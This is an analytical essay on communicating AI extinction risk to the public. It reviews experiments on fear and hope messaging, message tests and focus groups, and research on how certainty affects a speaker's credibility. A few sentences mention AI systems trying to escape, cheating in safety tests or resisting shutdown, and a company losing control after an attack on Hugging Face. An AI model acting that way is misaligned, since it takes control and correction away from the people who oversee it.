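Johanna Roniger tested fearful and hopeful messages about AI risk itself for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford in 2023. Roniger randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if bad actors misused them or if they got out of control. One article described only the dangers, a hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and a mixed one moved from fear to hope.

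The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Among people who read the frightening article, 9% rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's. Readers found this article less credible than the others, which offset some of the effect of the fear it aroused.

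Roniger measured support for regulation by asking whether a federal agency should oversee AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles raised support above the control group's level. The hopeful article had the highest average, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant. Readers who felt more afraid were more likely to support regulation. The hopeful article seems to have raised support about as much as the frightening one partly because readers found it more credible and became more confident that regulation would work.

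The frightening article did the most to raise support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Fear was associated with more support for a pause, and hope with less. This makes sense, because readers who have just learned that people are making progress on the problem have less reason to want everyone to stop. Believing that something can be done means believing in a particular response, and confidence in one response can weaken the case for another. A campaigner for a halt may lose support by praising safety research, whereas a campaigner for safety standards can probably only gain by explaining that they work.

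The frightening and hopeful articles also made people slightly more inclined to read about AI risk and to start conversations about it over the next six months. Roniger noted afterwards that Republicans saw more risk than other participants but were less supportive of regulation. Frightening them further may not win their support for a bill if they doubt that the federal government can fix the problem.

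Roniger wrote only one article for each emotion, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. The explanations involving credibility and efficacy also rest on correlations. A reader who already favoured regulation may have rated it as more effective for that reason. Roniger also advises caution because the study tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses. For the dispute over absolutism, the main limitation is that the articles said only that AI could cause a catastrophe, not that it would. A six-month pause is also much easier to imagine than a worldwide halt with no end date.

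Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot study in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. This agrees with Roniger's finding that a short text can move people. However, the participants reported their own change of mind, and people often tell a researcher what they think the researcher wants to hear.

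### Do reminders of death make people dismiss the message?

Terror management theory gives a reason to expect that "everyone dies" will fail whatever remedy accompanies it. Greenberg, Pyszczynski and Solomon proposed in 1986 that people keep their anxiety about death under control by protecting their self-esteem and their culture's view of the world. A reminder of death makes them defend both more strongly. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, apply this to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They expect most of the public to notice such a stark message and then actively dismiss it. (In their own message test, extinction did worse than every other theme, but a comparison of themes cannot show that thoughts of death were the reason.)

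Some of their other examples fit the theory badly. They report that news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with an AI drew intense public interest, and that searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time, even though that story is also about death. They also count *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, as a success in mobilising the public, and explain that the danger did not seem abstract because many viewers had personal memories of bombed cities. But if familiarity made the film work, unfamiliarity may be what hurts the extinction message, rather than the mention of death. That would be better news for campaigners, because they can make a scenario easier to imagine but can't warn about extinction without bringing up death.

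Tannenbaum and colleagues could test the theory directly on fear appeals because people in 89 of their 248 samples had read messages containing the word "death". The theory predicts that these messages work poorly at first, while people are pushing away the thought of death, and better after a delay. The researchers concluded that the data did not support this.

Their figures leave more room for doubt than that verdict does. When researchers measured the outcome on the same day, the average effect was 0.16 for messages that mentioned death and 0.34 for those that did not. Tannenbaum and colleagues treated two averages as different only if their margins of error did not overlap, and these overlapped slightly. That is a strict standard, and the difference would be significant under a conventional test. The messages also differed in topic, so mentioning death may not be the cause. Even if it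 was, it only halved the immediate effect. People still moved slightly towards what the message recommended, which does not suggest that most of them dismissed it.

The theory's replication record is mixed. A 1994 experiment found that Americans who had just thought about their own death more strongly preferred a writer who praised the United States to one who criticised it. Many Labs 4, which repeated the experiment at many universities, did not find the effect, with or without advice from the original researchers. Defenders of the theory dispute how the project analysed its data. The experiment also concerned national loyalty, so even a successful replication would not have shown that people dismiss warnings about death. The theory therefore provides weak support for a prediction about how most of the public will respond to a book.

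People who heard the book's argument in person were generally not put off by it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of people who attended a talk and a two-sided conversation about the book at Harvard University in March 2026. Among the 89 who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it.

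These people had chosen to attend an event about the end of humanity, and half of them already put the risk at 50% or more, so they were among the people least likely to avoid the topic. No comparison group heard a hedged version, and a higher estimate of the risk does not show that anyone left believing a treaty was possible. Only the self-described experts moved in the other direction, with 20% lowering their estimate and none raising it. Terror management theory gives no reason to expect death to frighten experts more than newcomers, so the experts probably just found the argument less convincing.

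## Extinction compared with jobs, children and other nearer harms

The people who went to hear about the book at Harvard had already chosen to think about extinction. Campaigners who want to reach everyone else could talk about other AI harms instead, including lost jobs, chatbots that harm children, surveillance, and higher electricity bills near data centres. Some advocates of regulation think these nearer harms, unlike extinction, can get the public involved in politics. Their main evidence is a message test that Trippenbach and colleagues ran on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025.

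### The Seismic test

Researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They wanted to know which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best on average. Those about children also did very well, and their scores varied least. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. People tended to pick messages on the other three themes as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last.

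The paper's abstract says that existential risk did worst "across all demographics", which overstates the result. In the detailed findings, existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Three messages are also a small sample of possible messages about extinction. One message, about an AI that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real, accounts for much of the mental health theme's low score. Without it, that theme's average rises to zero, where people pick a message as best and worst equally often. A single clumsy message could have lowered the extinction theme's average just as much.

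Jobs may be a less useful topic for campaigners than their first-place ranking suggests. People in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone who thinks this way may find a message about jobs compelling and still see no reason to write to Congress.

The people who ran the test had a stake in the result. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, whose earlier report identified the audiences that the paper recommends for campaigns about nearer harms. A third works for Blue State, a campaign agency. They also argue against extinction messages on psychological grounds before describing the test, which they present as validating that argument. But they say warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and they want a campaign on nearer harms partly because they think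 it could reduce catastrophic risks too.

### What last place means

The test used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages drawn at random from a set of 18. On average, a person saw each message about 3.3 times and each theme 10 times. Across the sample, each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance is unlikely to explain a large gap between themes.

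In the simplest version of the scoring,

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown.

Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the pluses and minuses cancel and the average score across all 18 messages is zero. Some messages therefore have to score below zero, even if all of them would make readers more likely to act.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message about jobs leads 12 more people in every 100 to sign a petition, and one about extinction leads 5 more. People who judge the messages accurately would rank extinction below jobs. They would give the same ranking if both messages did worse by 8 people in 100, so that the jobs message gained 4 signatures and the extinction message lost 3. The test therefore cannot distinguish a message that helps a little from one that does harm.

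An experiment with a control group can show whether a message raises support at all. In Johanna Roniger's experiment, all three articles about catastrophic risks from AI raised support for regulation. A message about extinction can evidently rank last among six themes and still persuade some people.

Survey respondents can also rank extinction below climate change without thinking that talk of extinction is absurd. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that Americans who rejected the Center for AI Safety's statement because they had other priorities mentioned climate change particularly often.

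Extinction's last place still matters to a campaign that can afford only one advertisement, but an average can obscure strong support from a minority. If a tenth of readers found extinction by far the most compelling theme and everyone else found it the least compelling, it would finish last, yet it might recruit more volunteers than a theme that everybody mildly liked. The ranking also isn't evidence against absolutism in particular. Trippenbach and colleagues compared themes and persuasive tactics, not degrees of certainty, so a hedged warning about extinction might have come last as well.

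### A British trial with a real petition

Social Change Lab, a British research group, used a design that avoids forced choice. Its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes splitting people between different AI harms and measuring what they are willing to do, including whether they sign a petition or join a campaign. In the trial of 3,467 British adults, published in March 2026, extinction again came last. It scored 14 on an index of willingness to act, compared with 100 for environmental harms, 58 for jobs and 38 for harm to relationships. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

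The British result is better evidence than the American test that extinction mobilises fewer people than other harms, because it does not rely on readers to predict which message would move them. The two results differ more on what to use instead, since jobs dominated in the United States but did only moderately well in Britain. Extinction's score of 14 only measures it relative to other harms, so it does not show that reading about extinction made anyone less willing to act.

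Protests fit the same pattern. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the organisers count around 300 people at a march through London's King's Cross in February 2026 and call it the largest protest solely about the risks of AI. A petition against one proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered over 1,800 signatures, and the project did not go ahead. Signing a petition is much easier than marching. Opponents of a data centre also have a local decision to fight and a fair chance of winning, which may matter more than whether their campaign is about electricity or extinction.

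### Focus groups before and after a real incident

A single message can address both nearer harms and extinction. In July and August 2026, Engagious, an American research firm, tested scripts that began with nearer harms and went on to catastrophe. It held separate sessions for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down while they listen, so researchers can see which lines win them over and which put them off.

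The July script supported its claims about catastrophe by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For August, the firm replaced the executives with an account of the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed the future dangers as scaremongering.

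The firm concluded that a real example of harm was needed to make catastrophe plausible. The results fit that conclusion, but the example was not the only change. The August script also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, which scored much better. Engagious does not name a sponsor, report the number of participants or give scores for the two scripts. The July result also does not prove that warnings fail without an incident, because a listener who distrusts Musk's opinion may still accept a warning from somebody else.

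The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence that companies can lose control of their AI systems, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone. A campaigner who uses it to support the absolutist claim still has to convince the audience that AI would go from a break-in to ending humanity. The August script required less of its audience. It listed people causing catastrophes with AI and people using AI to control others, as well as AI threatening humans by itself.

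Participants supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe:

- government tests of AI systems for risks, run by the Department of Energy;
- compulsory reports of worrying incidents;
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis;
- tighter export controls on AI chips;
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing;
- a stronger say for citizens over data centres.

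A campaigner who wants only these rules may not need to mention extinction. Conservatives mistrusted bureaucracy, so they accepted the specific measures more readily than the general idea of "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

None of the six would stop a company from building a superintelligence. Participants came closest to MIRI's demand when they discussed China. Some conservative men worried that American rules would leave China free to carry on, and for that reason most of them supported a binding international agreement, which is part of MIRI's remedy.

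### One victim or billions

Extinction may do badly in these comparisons because it is hard to picture. In another experiment, researchers gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about an AI harm: biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of a chemical weapon. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one with statistics on the scale of the problem. Every story raised concern about AI, but those about a single victim raised it significantly more. Readers also found those stories more vivid, and in a statistical analysis this vividness accounted for the difference in concern.

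The most compelling story described the victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was the only one set in an imagined future, since the others drew on news reports. This suggests that people can also respond to harms that haven't happened yet. A campaigner could try the same approach with extinction by focusing on one family rather than on the billions who would die. But a nerve agent attack resembles crimes that readers have heard of, while a story about superintelligence would have to make a stranger sequence of events believable.

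A personal story can also fail, as the message about the AI therapist did in the Seismic test, perhaps because one sentence is too short to make readers care about anybody. Making a risk more vivid also does not reliably change what people want the government to do. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, had people write stories with an AI system about how a distant risk would affect their own lives. Compared with reading an expert's story, this made cuts to science funding and attacks on satellites feel closer by almost the same amount (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations), but it raised policy support by only 0.16 for science funding, compared with 0.54 for satellite security.

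### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics make the stronger complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that a focus on extinction would distract from nearer harms. Noema magazine published the essay in 2023, after the Center for AI Safety had called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. A government can pass only so many laws a year, they write, and researchers and funders also have to choose their priorities. They add that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole society can fix on one danger. In their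 view, if extinction becomes one of society's highest priorities, surveillance, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers must get less attention.

They add that rules written to address superintelligence may work badly for other problems. For instance, limits on the open release of AI models could make it harder for a dangerous system to spread, but could also hamper efforts to make AI transparent or prevent monopolies.

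They also compare prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because wrongly disbelieving would bring an infinite loss. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so extinction would outrank every other problem however unlikely it was. This is a fair objection to advocates who rely on a tiny probability, but it does not apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who think extinction is the expected result of building superintelligence with present methods. If they are right, moving attention from biased software to superintelligence would be sensible. Calling that shift a distraction assumes that the danger is small, which is what the two sides disagree about.

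Attention may not work as Richards and colleagues describe. People who become alarmed about extinction might pay less attention to something unrelated to AI, or they might take every danger from AI more seriously. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that discussing a rogue superintelligence could draw policymakers' attention to AI safety, though they worry that it might backfire.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for such distraction in three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and half of those in the second were British. They read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines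 in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in style.

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing multiple hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | Not measured | +0.25* |
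| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it happened (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one result suggests that extinction messaging distracts people from nearer harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened, though the result just missed significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, against the usual limit of 0.05). A contrast effect could explain this, since a biased hiring program looks minor beside human extinction. But in the third study, which was larger and had participants rate every statement, there was a small change in the opposite direction that could easily be due to chance. In the first study, the extinction headlines made people think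 AI was more capable of causing immediate harm.

These experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make ordinary people less concerned about job losses. They are less informative about priorities, because people can rate both dangers as serious, whereas a legislature has to decide which bill to take up first. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was careful to say only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes and Gilardi also did not compare headlines that expressed certainty with hedged ones. Any contrast effect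 would probably be strongest for a message that everyone will die, because it leaves the least reason to care about anything else.

The distraction argument gets little support from what institutions did after extinction became a major topic in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. In 2025 California passed a law on companion chatbots in the same session as SB 53, its law on catastrophic risks. Britain's AI summit in November 2023 fits the argument better, because three of its four discussions of risk covered subjects related to extinction. Nobody knows what these institutions would have done without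 the warnings, so the record rules out only a drastic shift of attention.

### Would a broad coalition demand limits on superintelligence?

If few people join a campaign over extinction and many join over nearer harms, campaigners could build a movement on the nearer harms and hope that it also reduces the risk of extinction. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 essay in Transformer, argues for this. Alex McCoy, who works on building a left-wing coalition at the advocacy group Humans First, says there that people worried about AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless they join forces with other constituencies. He expects the people AI is already hurting to fight hardest. He also thinks their complaints and the risk of extinction both arise because a few investors and executives are gaining enormous power without any check on it.

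John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction but thinks campaigners have to take "side roads to get to the destination". He says a movement should seek out people who worry about their children, data centres and everything else AI is doing to them.

The essay also cites the Seismic test as showing that existential risk ranks last among the public's AI concerns in every demographic. But the test compared how compelling people found 18 messages, not what worried them, and the youngest adults did not rank extinction last. The essay's practical point still holds, because even fourth out of six is a poor basis for a mass movement.

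Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks such a movement would lose its purpose. He fears an "omnicause" that takes up everyone's complaints about AI and drops extinction when a law is being written. He says popular demands such as a moratorium on data centres do not necessarily make good policy. He thinks AI safety advocates' strongest assets are the credibility of their experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the groups that organise will decide what the law contains.

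McCoy could be right about how to get a law passed, and Leicht about what it would leave out. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that clean air, biodiversity and energy security were once separate causes that came together as "the environment". They argue that anger over chatbots and teenage suicide could similarly lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help against larger dangers. They concede that the anger could instead lead to age limits and parental controls, which might satisfy the public without giving regulators any wider powers.

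Britain's Online Safety Act shows that concern about harm to children can lead to some regulation of AI. The death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen harmful material on Instagram, helped to build support for the law, which gave a regulator powers that later governments could extend. The government has since extended the Act to AI chatbots. But the extensions have dealt with further kinds of harmful content, and nothing in the Act limits how capable an AI system a company may build.

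Whether such laws count as success depends on what a campaigner fears. Safety tests and audits could prevent a terrorist from using a chatbot to make a weapon, or reveal that a system had tried to escape. But someone who accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would think a coalition had failed if it won all these measures and then stopped campaigning.

Voters seem likely to stop pressing for more once they get mandatory AI standards. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that 66% preferred mandatory standards to a ban on more powerful AI, and 21% preferred the ban. When the only alternative to a ban was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. A politician who wants to satisfy these voters with as little regulation as possible would offer them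 standards. Voters would insist on a ban only if someone persuaded them that standards were not enough, and stories about jobs or children give them little reason to think so.

A halt might also divide the coalition. If stopping AI development caused a recession, people who had joined to protect their jobs would have good reason to oppose the halt. Others would never join a movement that was only about extinction, because they think that danger is exaggerated and already see AI doing serious damage in other ways.

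Bernie Sanders is the best counterexample to Leicht's fear. He has built his career on opposing billionaires and defending workers, yet he proposed a ban on superintelligence. Transformer reports that he had met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in February 2026. They may have influenced him, but he did not need his supporters to rank extinction first before he could propose a ban. He has not shown that his supporters would insist on a ban if Congress instead offered safety tests and help for displaced workers.

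Campaigners could also put both subjects in one message, as Engagious did. Its script began with jobs and children, then covered the attack on Hugging Face, catastrophe, and finally the proposed rules. Advocates who fear extinction most can use that order honestly, as long as the nearer harms also worry them. It avoids the evasiveness that Soares thinks politicians notice, because listeners hear about the larger danger before the request.

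## Certainty and the credibility of the speaker

Campaigners who warn of extinction have to decide how sure to sound. "Everyone dies" and "there is a 20% chance that everyone dies" describe the same event with different degrees of certainty. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigns people to read one sentence or the other and compares their beliefs afterwards. The nearest evidence comes from research on official statistics, climate predictions and witnesses in court.

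Much of the older research suggests that a flat claim like "everyone dies" persuades better than a hedged one. People tend to believe whoever sounds sure, a habit psychologists call the "confidence heuristic". Lauren Howe, a social psychologist, recalls in *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* that this seemed to leave scientists with a dilemma, since honest scientists often aren't sure.

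### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

It costs very little if the speaker puts numbers on the uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, some participants read only that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". (Other participants read about tigers or global temperatures, with similar results.)

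Across the four online experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had no measurable effect on trust in the source. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and in the source by 0.21. When they then varied a live BBC News article about unemployment, giving a range had no measurable effect on readers' trust in either the figure or the statisticians.

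Those experiments concerned facts about the present. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) also tested a forecast in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. In May 2020 they told British adults that about 591 people a day would probably die of COVID-19 in the coming week. Adding a range of 371 to 1,081 did not reduce trust in the forecast or the people who made it, but a vague caveat again reduced trust in the number. Nothing they tried increased trust in a speaker, and they cite another study in which giving a range for future COVID-19 deaths lowered trust in scientists.

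Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019), in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists’ predictions*, found that giving a range of outcomes can increase trust in scientists. They surveyed 1,174 Americans, some of whom read that global warming would raise the sea by about four feet. Others read the same estimate with a best case of one foot and a worst case of seven. The second group trusted scientists more and took the problem more seriously. Adding only a worst case had no such effect. The gain also disappeared when participants read a further warning, quoted by Stanford News (2019), that storm surges could make matters worse "in unpredictable ways".

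A campaigner who says that AI could kill everyone is giving only the worst case. Howe's result suggests that also describing a good outcome might make the warning more credible, but a sea-level estimate is a poor model for extinction. Readers who learn that the sea will rise by one to seven feet still expect it to rise, whereas readers who learn that there is a 20% chance of extinction should expect to survive. Because the hedge changes the claim about extinction, it may leave the audience much less alarmed even if it doesn't reduce their trust in the speaker.

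The single word "could" probably makes less difference. Van der Bles and colleagues found that adding "estimated" to a figure did not lower trust or make readers see the figure as less certain. Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which "may" and "possibly" had no effect on how credible a statement seemed. Jacob Coxon's "could kill us all" therefore probably did little to hurt his credibility, and many readers may not have taken it as a hedge.

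### How a stated probability sounds

AI researchers use "p(doom)" for their personal estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. To them, 10% can just mean that they are very unsure about an unprecedented technology. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that almost nobody would accept such odds from a drug or a nuclear reactor, and asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety quoting them just before takeoff.

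Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% shows how alarming a hedged claim can be. Many people took it for a blunder or for marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport found the replies to Coxon's resignation, including Hubinger's, more shocking than the resignation itself. Much of the estimate's force came from Hubinger's job leading alignment research at a company building the technology, and the same figure from an outside critic might have sounded mild.

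A stated number can also reassure people. AI Impacts, a research group, informally polled about 570 Americans, asking most of them for their p(doom) before and after they read one of eleven arguments. Beforehand, the average was 24% and the median 11%. According to AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the argument that experts take extinction seriously was the least effective at raising these estimates. That argument gave 5% as an example of the experts' estimates, and a reader of the results suggested that this figure had pulled people's estimates down towards it.

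The poll is weak evidence, because its control argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music, was rated third most compelling. But the reader's explanation is plausible. If it is right, an honest speaker with a low estimate can calm an audience they hoped to alarm. A speaker who says 20% is less likely to do this, because most of the people polled started with a lower estimate.

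Presenting counterarguments may weaken a message more than giving a probability does. In the first round of the poll, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. In later rounds without counterarguments, estimates rose slightly on average. One reader proposed answering each counterargument so that the sceptic did not always have the last word.

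### When a confident speaker turns out to be wrong

Confidence helps a speaker until the listener catches a mistake. In an experiment reported in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), people judged two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one less so. According to the British Psychological Society's summary, people at first believed the confident witness more. They found the less confident witness more credible after learning that both had made a mistake unrelated to the accident, about what they were doing earlier that day.

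Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found in *Cheap talk and credibility* that confidence helped accurate advisers, while confident advisers who were inaccurate had little credibility. But when people could not find out how accurate an adviser had been, or finding out was costly, they relied on confidence instead.

The confident witness's advantage is the best experimental argument for the absolutist message. Nobody can check what a superintelligence would do before someone builds one, so a voter who knows nothing else about Yudkowsky and Soares may well take their certainty as a sign that they know. The advantage would shrink with an audience that can check their other claims, since even an unrelated mistake hurt the confident witness's credibility. It would probably be smallest among AI researchers, who know the most about both men's past predictions.

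A confident speaker can also give good reasons. In further experiments with opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that credibility depended on whether a witness had been justified in believing what they said, and that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. Readers of the whole book can judge whether its certainty is justified, but people who hear only the title get the certainty without the reasons for it.

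### Failed forecasts and a claim with no date

Environmentalists have been predicting catastrophe by particular dates for half a century. For *Apocalypse now?* (2021), Rode and Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of climate apocalypse going back to 1970. Their university describes the findings in *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). By the end of 2020, the dates for 48 of the predictions had passed, and all 48 had failed. About 43% of the 79 expressed no uncertainty about the date. The predicted catastrophe was on average 22 years away in forecasts made before 2000 and 21 years away in later ones.

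Rode and Fischbeck argue that a string of failures like this can make the public distrust sound climate science. They did not measure trust, so this remains a prediction, though the witness experiment supports it. For extinction forecasts, the perfect record of failure is also partly inevitable, because nobody would be left to record one that came true.

Rode and Fischbeck also found a reason why people keep making such forecasts. Forecasts that mentioned no uncertainty turned up in more search results. They suspect that the media prefer certainty and therefore favour non-scientists, who hedge less. Fame could explain some of the difference, since the confident forecasters included the future King Charles, whose opinions would have attracted coverage with or without a hedge. Coxon's post also shows that a hedged warning can reach a huge audience.

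The book sets no date for extinction, so it avoids the most obvious risk to its credibility. Yudkowsky has long refused to give one. In a passage quoted on LessWrong, he called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", though he admitted that his behaviour implied a median date well before 2050. Coxon was less careful, saying that AI's builders believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If the decade ends without a catastrophe, critics will be able to quote that claim against him.

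Hubinger did give a period, the next decade, but his probability protects his credibility if humanity survives it. Suppose one forecaster had put the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10% and another had put it at 99%. Survival would have been 90 times more likely under the first forecast (90%) than under the second (1%). If humanity survived, the first forecaster's reputation would hardly suffer, while the second would lose almost all credibility.

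Leaving out the date only partly protects a speaker, because listeners tend to forget the conditions attached to a claim. The climate scenario RCP8.5 was conditional, much like the book's claim, and described what would happen if greenhouse gas emissions became very high. When experts began to treat such high emissions as implausible, Net Zero Watch's *The downgrading of the climate apocalypse* presented the change as a warning against "manufactured certainty and moral panic". Net Zero Watch campaigns against climate policy and had a strong motive to read the scenario uncharitably, as opponents of AI regulation would with the book's claim.

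The condition in the book's title, "if anyone builds it," is also vague. If a company announces that it has built a superintelligence and everyone is still alive a month later, opponents will say that the prediction has failed. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the system does not qualify, or that it is not yet ready to act. Either reply could be correct, but to an outsider it would sound as if they were changing the prediction after it had failed. They could reduce this risk by stating now which abilities a system would need before the prediction applied.

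Rode and Fischbeck advise forecasters who want their big predictions believed to make small ones first, regularly and with stated uncertainties. MIRI could do this without weakening its main claim. It could publish probabilities for what AI systems will do in next year's safety tests, such as how often they will cheat or resist shutdown, and then report how accurate they were. A good record would give listeners feedback they otherwise lack, though it would not prove that superintelligence kills everyone.

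### What a listener can infer from "certain"

A simple calculation shows why a speaker's good record, or any other sign of reliability, matters so much. Suppose a listener initially thinks a speaker is equally likely to be an alarmist or calibrated, meaning that the speaker's confidence matches how often they are right. A calibrated speaker calls 10% of the claims they consider "certain" and is right about 95% of those. An alarmist calls every claim "certain" and is right 10% of the time.

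An alarmist is ten times likelier to say "certain", so hearing the word changes the odds that the speaker is calibrated from 1:1 to 1:10, a chance of about 9%. The chance that the claim is true is then

0.09 × 0.95 + 0.91 × 0.10 ≈ 0.18.

The alarmist's record implies that about one in ten of these claims is true. If both speakers consider the same sort of claims, hearing "certain" raises the listener's confidence in a claim only from 10% to 18%.

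Now suppose an outsider endorses the speaker, and that outsiders are ten times as likely to endorse calibrated speakers as alarmists. The odds that the speaker is calibrated rather than alarmist return to 1:1, and the chance that the claim is true rises to about 53%. In this example, the endorsement is much stronger evidence for the claim than the speaker's certainty.

An endorsement's value depends on how well the endorser can tell the two kinds of speaker apart. If outsiders were only twice as likely to endorse a calibrated speaker as the other kind, the listener would end up at 24%. Most of the praise on the book's website that Soares finds encouraging comes from people outside AI research. A retired general is independent of MIRI, which helps, but he may not be much better than a congressional aide at judging whether Yudkowsky is right about AI. Hubinger's support for Coxon was stronger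 evidence because Hubinger knows the subject and his employer had no obvious reason to welcome his support.

Saying "there is a 20% chance" would persuade this listener slightly more than saying "certain". The alarmist never says this, so the listener would conclude that the speaker was calibrated and believe the 20%. Real alarmists, however, can learn to quote probabilities. "Certain" also works better with listeners who already trust the speaker. Someone who starts out ten times more confident that the speaker is calibrated will reach 53% on hearing "certain", without any endorsement. Absolutist claims should therefore persuade admirers far more than strangers.

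### The Harvard audience

The only study of people hearing the book's case from one of its authors is the Harvard study from March 2026. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Soares himself wrote it up as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Kestin questioned him for 35, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

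The 89 people who answered both surveys estimated the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose by 20 points, but this overstates the effect because people chose between wide ranges and the median only had to move from one range to the next. Most people (61%) did not change their answer.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
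|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

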